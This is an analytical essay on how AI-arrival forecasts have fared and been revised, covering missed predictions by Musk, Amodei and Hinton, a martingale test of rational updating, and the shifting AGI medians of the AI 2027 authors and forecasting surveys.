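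People who publish a date are also unusual, since someone who thinks AI is two centuries away has little reason to write about it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Most were therefore far more cautious than Simon or Minsky, and the last group still hasn't been proved wrong.

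Despite its bias, the collection shows that confident public predictions of AI within about twenty years were common for decades, and that at least 15 had failed by 2012. That is enough to refute the claim that AI is likely to arrive within twenty years because an expert says so. The collection can't show how accurate AI researchers are in general, because most of them published no predictions.

The comparison between experts and non-experts is weaker evidence than it seems. With only 62 expert and 33 non-expert predictions, a gap of less than about 20 percentage points between the two groups' shares in the 16-to-25-year band could be due to chance. The groups could also have predicted similar waits for very different reasons.

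Another problem with judging a forecast by its resemblance to past failures is that forecasters at different times have different evidence. A 1965 prediction that AI was 20 years away was wrong, but the same prediction made in 2010 points to 2030, which hasn't arrived. The past failures should make readers ask what is different this time, and a good forecaster will have an answer.

### Musk, Amodei and Hinton

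Recent claims with short deadlines are easier to judge because the people who made them are still explaining them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five such claims by September and recorded four as misses. The site chooses "the loudest public predictions", so the 20% success rate isn't an estimate of how often AI forecasts in general come true.

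For its one hit, the ledger leaves out the probability that the forecaster gave. It credits Yudkowsky with predicting that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened when a Google DeepMind system scored 35 points out of 42. In a disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky had given the event at least a 16% chance and Christiano about 8%. The result favours Yudkowsky by at least two to one, but he hadn't said that it would happen. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year. The ledger records this as a miss, although a "may" without a probability can hardly be wrong.

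Elon Musk said in 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In spring 2024 he said AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. The ledger lists that forecast as missed. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said it might happen by the end of the year and no later than 2027. His date for AI smarter than all humans combined moved from 2029 to 2030 or 2031.

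Musk simply postponed his prediction. The event is the same, though he has never defined "smarter", and he still puts it one to two years away. He needed strong new evidence to keep the wait that short after a miss. AI's rapid improvement in 2025 provided some, but Musk gave the new date without explaining why the old one had been wrong, and his record with self-driving cars is a reason to demand an explanation.

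Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first deadline fell in September 2025. The ledger lists the prediction as missed, which is right for software in general. That October, Amodei said the prediction was already true within Anthropic and at several companies it works with.

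He may have been right about Anthropic, but in March he had not limited his prediction about code to a few companies that had adopted AI unusually early. Narrowing it afterward was a fairly mild redefinition. The narrower claim is specific and could have been false, and someone with access to the company's records could check it. He would have done better to say that the general prediction had failed and the narrower one had succeeded. Counting lines also overstates the AI's contribution, since a programmer who tells the AI what to write and repairs the result is still doing much of the work.

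Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He then said it might take ten years, which have also now passed, but that there were already plenty of radiologists. Two websites that quote him end the quotation before he mentions ten years.

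The ledger's test of Geoffrey Hinton's forecast is whether AI displaced radiologists, and it didn't. The number of radiologists in the United States rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is a shortage. His advice to stop training radiologists was therefore wrong, since following it would have made the shortage worse. But he also predicted that AI would perform better than radiologists, which a head count doesn't measure. AI can match specialists at spotting particular diseases in a scan while a person still handles rare cases, talks to other doctors and takes responsibility for the diagnosis.

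In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Limiting the claim to images narrows it after the fact, and "wrong about the timing" is one of the standard defences that Tetlock recorded. But Hinton also publicly admitted a specific error, which Simon and Kurzweil seldom did. A full correction would have included a new date for AI that reads scans better than radiologists, and a way to tell when it had arrived.

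## Judging the revised distributions

Kurzweil has kept his two dates for decades, while the *AI 2027* forecasters now revise theirs every few months. Critics and defenders disagree about whether such revisions are evasion or learning. We can partly check who is right without knowing anything about AI, because a rational forecaster's revisions have the martingale property, which means that their current probability equals the one they expect, on average, to hold later.

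Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance. They think there is a 60% chance that next year's models will impress them enough to raise this to 40%, and that otherwise they will lower it to 10%. Their expected probability next year is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10%, or 28%, so they should say 28% today.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, built a test on this property. They compare how much someone's probability moves with how much more certain the person becomes:

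Movement = the sum of (new probability − old probability)² over all revisions

Uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is highest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Over any period, a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. This is because, when a forecaster moves from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q), which averages zero because q averages p.

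Their example has an observer who watches two fair coins land, one after the other, and wants to know whether both will be heads.

| Result | Probability of two heads, before and after each toss | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four results are equally likely, so the expected movement is a quarter of 12/16, or 3/16. The observer starts with an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 3/16, and ends with none.

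Someone who keeps swinging between 30% and 70% adds 0.16 to their movement with each swing without becoming any surer. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% should accumulate only 0.25, on average, by the time the question is settled. Augenblick and Rabin prove that such a forecaster has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 2.69, and their numerical work suggests that the true threshold for a 5% chance is about 1.31. About eight swings between 30% and 70% would reach that lower threshold.

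Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved about 20% more than their gain in certainty justified, and those who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came close to passing the test. The forecasters seem to overreact to news or forget what they already knew. Careless reporting can also inflate movement, but Augenblick and Rabin calculated that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the 20%. Nobody has shown that AGI forecasters also move too much, and they rarely get the quick results that geopolitical forecasters do.

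Someone who moves too little is much harder to catch. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each quiet day raises his chance slightly, so if he wins, an observer's probability has crept upwards in tiny steps with almost no total movement, even though the observer did nothing wrong. A forecast of AGI by 2030 can creep downwards in the same way as time passes without AGI.

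### What a list of dates can't show

The test relies on probabilities running from 0% to 100%, which makes a 40-point change large in any setting, whereas dates have no such fixed range. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of expected values, however erratic, there is some situation in which a rational person would very probably report exactly that sequence.

Suppose AGI has a known 10% chance of arriving each year, so that its expected date is always ten years away. Nine times in ten, a year passes without AGI and the forecaster moves the expected date one year later. One time in ten, AGI arrives nine years before the expected date. The average change is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 years. A critic who saw only the postponements would see the date move later every year, even though the forecaster was rational.

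A forecaster who published the variance of the date as well as its expected value would give critics the scale they lack for judging revisions, because the squared revisions to the expected date must, on average, add up to the fall in variance. In practice AGI forecasters publish medians, partly because the expected date of something that may never happen can be infinite. The martingale property doesn't apply to medians.

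A forecaster's past medians can't show whether they updated rationally. To judge that, critics need the probabilities the forecaster gave over time that one event would happen by one fixed date. The forecaster doesn't have to publish these at regular intervals, since one revision that combines several months of news is as useful for this purpose as several small ones.

### Two forecasters' medians

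In January 2026, Eli Lifland compiled his and Daniel Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Few forecasters have published such a complete record of changing their minds. The last entry in each table below comes from the project's April update, which shifted both medians for TED-AI earlier by about a year and a half.

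| Kokotajlo's forecast | Median for AGI | Basis or stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred from his 30% chance by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred from his 40% chance by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 50% chance of a "point of no return" by then |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None listed |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None listed, though he had joined OpenAI that year |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument from test scores by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic |
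| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | None listed |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Fast progress in AI agents that write code |

| Lifland's forecast | Median for AGI | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Close to an estimate by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy |
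| July 2022 | 2050 | Mathematics and general-knowledge scores far above his forecasts |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten; probably GPT-4 and other fast progress |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Forgotten; partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | An early version of his own model, and high RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Two finished versions of that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI had slowed some work down |
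| November 2025 | 2035 | Interim results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The finished model, with his own adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | The same progress in coding agents |

Kokotajlo's move from 2050 to 2030 within a single year is hard to interpret because the event he was forecasting also changed. His Metaculus forecasts were about when machines would match human intelligence. In November 2020 he was forecasting a point of no return, which could come before AGI. OpenAI released GPT-3 between the two forecasts, and it may have changed his mind a good deal, but nobody can separate its effect from the effect of changing the question. In 2023 his median was for a third event, AI becoming able to automate 99% of fully remote jobs.

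Lifland's postponement in July 2025 is one of the clearest cases of learning in either table. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, he credited two outside critics, Peter Johnson and a writer called titotal, with finding problems in the model published alongside the scenario. He changed the model, though he rejected titotal's view that this kind of forecasting has little value.

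Then, in April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The AI Futures Project cited a new version of METR's time-horizon measure and newly tested models that had kept to the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

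Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total revision. He lowered the requirement because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so this part of the revision deserves more suspicion than the rest. He didn't change the definition of an Automated Coder, though, so the old and new forecasts can still be proved wrong by the same standard.

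### Too few probabilities to test

Kokotajlo's first two entries suit the movement test best because both give a probability of the same event by 2040. He moved from 30% to 40%, which counts as movement of 0.1², or 0.01. His uncertainty rose by 0.03, from 0.21 to 0.24, so his excess movement was 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04.

That is no evidence against him, because any rational forecaster below 50% who receives news in favour of an event becomes less certain for a while. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main statistical test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take 300 steps of this size. A critic could instead follow several questions until they were settled. If each started at 30%, expected movement would be 0.21 per question, so about 14 questions would be enough, but the arrival of AGI is only one question.

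The same step shows how misleading medians can be. The AI Futures Project translated Kokotajlo's change of ten percentage points into a twenty-year shift in his median, from 2070 to 2050. His probability was spread so thinly over the later decades that a small change moved the median a long way. When a forecaster's probability is concentrated in a few years, the same ten points may move the median by only one year.

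Lifland made a similar revision. In 2021 he roughly shared Karnofsky's view that transformative AI had more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and a year later he put the chance at about 20%. The change adds at most another 0.01.

A rougher reconstruction is possible for Kokotajlo's forecast of AGI by the end of 2027. His median was still 2027 in January 2025, so he gave it about a 50% chance. Lifland told AXRP early in 2026 that Kokotajlo's figure was about 20%. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If the 65% was Kokotajlo's, his forecast fell 30 points and then rose 45, for a total movement (the sum of the squared changes) of about 0.29.

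He has therefore already moved slightly more than the 0.25 expected by the time the question resolves. The total will be about 0.42 if TED-AI arrives in time and about 0.72 if it doesn't. Both are well below 1.31, so a rational forecaster might make even this reversal. The reconstruction also leaves out the condition that the group added in August, which excludes futures with a slowdown and so raises the probability without any news about AI.

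### The year in the title

While the team was working on *AI 2027*, its lead author, Kokotajlo, moved his median for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028. Scott Alexander, who wrote much of the final text, disclosed this when the scenario came out in April 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He explained that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". His co-authors had later medians, and Alexander suggested that readers treat the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning that only about a fifth of the possibilities would be as fast.

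Readers of the scenario's own website, however, could at first easily have missed that the authors' medians lay beyond the year in the title, although the website stressed their uncertainty. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) introduced *AI 2027* as their "best guess" about the effects of superhuman AI and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. They added a paragraph about the mode and the median on 22 November 2025, more than seven months later.

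The phrase "best guess" is ambiguous when applied to a scenario. Lifland told AXRP that a story made from the most likely event of each month will be too uneventful. If a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, such a story will always leave it out, although the chance of it happening at least once in two years is about 52%. The team tried to avoid this by including some unlikely events. They thought 2027 was among the most likely years, but it would be a mistake to read the whole story as their most likely future.

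Lifland said the title had made people focus on the date more than the authors expected. Changing the year would have meant a lot of rewriting, which is an understandable reason to leave a draft alone but a weak one for keeping a forecast's most prominent number, especially when that number is in the title. The authors could have kept the story and chosen a different title.

Newspapers made the confusion worse in January 2026, when several reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his prediction. The AI Futures Project listed their errors. The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were once confident about 2027. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared Kokotajlo's old modal year with the output of the group's new model and presented that output as his view, although the model used Lifland's numbers by default at the time.

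The choice of comparison makes an enormous difference:

| Comparison for AGI | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's modal year with his later modal year | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median with his later median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
| Kokotajlo's modal year with his later median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3½ years |
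| Kokotajlo's modal year with Lifland's later median | 2027 | January 2035 | About 7½ years |

Only the first two rows describe a change in anyone's opinion. The project accepted some of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new modal years very prominently. The website now shows Kokotajlo's numbers first. Bouchard, one of the group's critics, handled this better than the newspapers did, because her dates of 2028 and then 2029 are comparable, though they slightly understate how far Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved.

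The checks for reinterpretation mostly favour the authors. They had published the difference between the modal year and the median before any date passed, so they didn't invent it to excuse a miss. Kokotajlo's confidence in AGI by the end of 2027 fell from about 50% to about 20%. If his only aim had been to protect the title, he could have kept the higher figure for another year. The group has moved its dates both earlier and later, and its newer forecasts could also be proved wrong.

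The forecasters are most open to criticism over the prominence of their announcement. Few people who saw "2027" on a website also read the announcement on a blog, and the forecasters benefited from a title that was more dramatic than most of their own medians. A reader who felt misled can fairly complain about how they presented the forecast, but that is different from saying that they changed its meaning afterwards.

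### The return to 2027

In November 2026 the group announced that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". Kokotajlo had given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, but now he and his colleagues all thought 2027 likely. They said their biggest reason was METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up.

They tried several ways to turn that estimate into a date. Simple extensions of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also took the thousands of futures their model had simulated, kept only those that matched the new speed-up, and got a median of February 2027. That is a reasonable way to apply Bayes' rule if the model is right. But the model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance, so the February date comes from unlikely simulations by a model they had just concluded was wrong. The simple extensions are cruder but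 depend less on that model.

The reversal also makes one of Lifland's earlier decisions look different. In April 2025 his model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he chose 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In August 2026 he wrote in the AI Futures Project update that he was glad he had chosen the later date. Three months later he expected an AI that could replace human researchers, a harder milestone, to arrive before December 2028.

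In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argued that forecasters had revised their estimates too far. This was a change of mind, because Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely supported METR's findings. METR's report was about automating AI research. People who expect AGI late often accept that this could happen soon, but doubt that an automated AI researcher could quickly learn everything else, because it would need data from outside the laboratory. METR's findings are about equally likely whether that doubt is right or wrong, so they are little evidence either way.

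Tadepalli also doubted how much of the acceleration came from AI. Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, as it should have done if AI had made them more productive. His earlier calculation had also used a sevenfold speed-up for each researcher, which would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI had asked its own researchers what they would give up to have the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, and their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That figure leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, but it is still a good reason to distrust the much larger numbers that staff report when asked directly how much faster they work.

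These objections count more against TED-AI in 2027 than against automated AI research that year. A forecaster could accept all of them and still move their date for automated AI research a year earlier.

### What the groups expected

Panels and surveys have moved as well, though their dates refer to different events and a different set of people may answer each time.

| Group | When asked | Event | Median date |
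|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2016 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus | Start of 2025 | Metaculus's definition of AGI | 2030 |
| Metaculus | End of 2025 | The same | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | A majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
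| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

The AI researchers barely changed their date in six years and then moved it by 13 years in one. ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared between the last two surveys, so a large revision isn't surprising. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used questions almost identical to the earlier ones, which rules out new wording as the main explanation. But it had 2,778 participants, about four times as many as in 2022, drawn from six publication venues rather than two. Some of the 13-year change may therefore come from who was surveyed. The martingale property applies to one person's beliefs, so it can't be used to judge a difference between two groups.

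The surveys also give reason not to take any of these dates literally. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 when all human occupations would become fully automatable, the median answer was 2116, 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. But machines doing every task better and more cheaply nearly implies that all occupations are automatable, so researchers who answered both questions carefully would not have put the dates so far apart.

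Metaculus's median forecast for general AI has moved in both directions. In 2020 it was about fifty years away, and by early 2025 it was about 2030. It then slipped by three years during 2025, and Bouchard extrapolated that slip to 2057. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians also moved to later dates in 2025 but moved to earlier ones in 2026, so her doubts about extending the trend were justified.

LEAP first asked about the date of AGI in spring 2026, so nobody can yet say whether its panel's forecasts of that date are shifting. On a related question, it has better evidence than the other groups because the same people answered twice. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

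Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Only 15% of participants raised their answers by more than a full level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much, so individuals disagreed about what the nine months had shown. These changes are roughly what we would expect from people learning from good but ambiguous news, but they are far too small to close the gap with the AI Futures Project.

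### Drift in one direction

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row. Time passing without AGI can't explain these moves, because it pushes a median later. By the earlier calculation, chance would produce such a run 1 time in 16, although this is only a rough guide for medians.

He may have received new evidence for early AGI five times, or he may have adjusted too little after each result and made up the rest later. His own reasons give some support to the second explanation. In 2021 he distrusted early dates because he thought the field attracted people who believed in them. In 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests, and at the end of 2024 RE-Bench scores were also higher than he expected. One surprise is ordinary, but after several in the same direction, a forecaster should begin to expect another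 and adjust the forecast for it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* describes a similar failure, in which people can accept an argument about AI in the abstract without feeling its force, then become much more worried when they see an impressive system. If they could have predicted that reaction, they should have been more worried already.

The martingale property limits such predictions. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 10% chance can give at most a 20% chance to ever raising that figure to 50%, because 20% of 50% is already the full 10%. A sceptic who says "10%, but I expect the next few models to convince me" is contradicting themselves.

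Todd found a specific reason his forecasts had been too slow. Test scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had treated it like a rise from 10% to 12%. He says that he corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is better evidence of learning than a new date would be, because he identified the error and others can check whether correcting it helped.

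The drift in these records is weaker evidence than it looks. Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus forecasters and the surveyed researchers all watched the same few models appear. If progress between 2020 and 2024 happened to be faster than most informed people expected, all four would have moved their forecasts earlier even if each had updated perfectly, and their shifts would be closer to one observation than to four.

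A drift towards later dates is easier to excuse in a single forecaster, because each month without news should slightly lower the probability that AI arrives by a given year. A drift towards earlier dates needs to be explained by news, and so does a probability that falls faster than it would from the passage of time alone.

The November revisions revived the argument about slow learning. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in many of them people seemed to be "fixing their failure to update previously". He asked what people had expected METR to find, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months. He also worried that some people were now overreacting, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

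His complaint is right if the companies' statements were credible. If they weren't, METR's report was new evidence, because an outside evaluator had confirmed the claims of companies that wanted to impress investors. Forecasters could have avoided the dispute by writing down in October what they expected METR to report. Tadepalli called the revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". This is a serious charge under the martingale property, because anyone who moved sharply towards 2027 on a high estimate of the speed-up should have been ready to move away from it on a low one.

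### Forecasters who listen to one another

Lifland was unusually candid about his mid-2024 revision, explaining that he had been spending time around people who expected AGI sooner. If forecasters influence each other this way, counting how many of them agree can overstate the evidence for their view.

The forecasters influence one another. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic, though he suspected that the slowing gains from training models on more text had already shaped his intuitions. His revision that August followed a conversation with Greenblatt. A year later, he chose five months as the doubling time for AI's help with coding, although Anthropic's surveys suggested about 3.6 months. He was partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer.

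Listening to informed people is sensible, and in the last two cases it made Kokotajlo more cautious, but it can lead forecasters to count the same evidence twice. Suppose two people each give AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and a new result has a likelihood ratio of two, which doubles the odds. The first person moves to 1 to 2, or 33%. The second treats the result and the first person's update as separate evidence and doubles the odds twice, reaching 50%. If the first person then defers to the second, both end up well above the 33% the result justified.

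The AI Futures Project handled one case of this carefully in its April 2026 update. Some researchers at AI companies were still predicting automated AI research sooner than the group did. The group reasoned that these predictions had to be some evidence that it could happen by 2029, since it would have had good reason to doubt that date if nobody at the companies had thought it possible. It gave this evidence little weight, noting that many other researchers expected automation later. Almost any fast-growing industry has optimists, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

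Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way as agreement between people. In August, Kokotajlo predicted the arrival of the Automated Coder in three ways, from time horizons, revenue and the speed-up in coding. He was struck that they "independently" gave nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three himself. The authors admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views, though they had tried to set their numbers before looking at the results. Lifland had seen the output of a simplified version before setting some of his. The agreement deserves some weight, but much less than if three people working separately had chosen the inputs.

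Disagreement that remains after a long conversation is more informative. On 27 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who had moved from Mechanize to Google DeepMind. Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040. The two agreed on more than Patel had expected, but they disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave this about a 20% chance and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

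If it happens, the result will favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1. If it hasn't happened by the start of 2029 and nobody has imposed a slowdown, the result will favour Erdil by at least 1.6 to 1. They also made predictions that can be checked sooner. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence by then.
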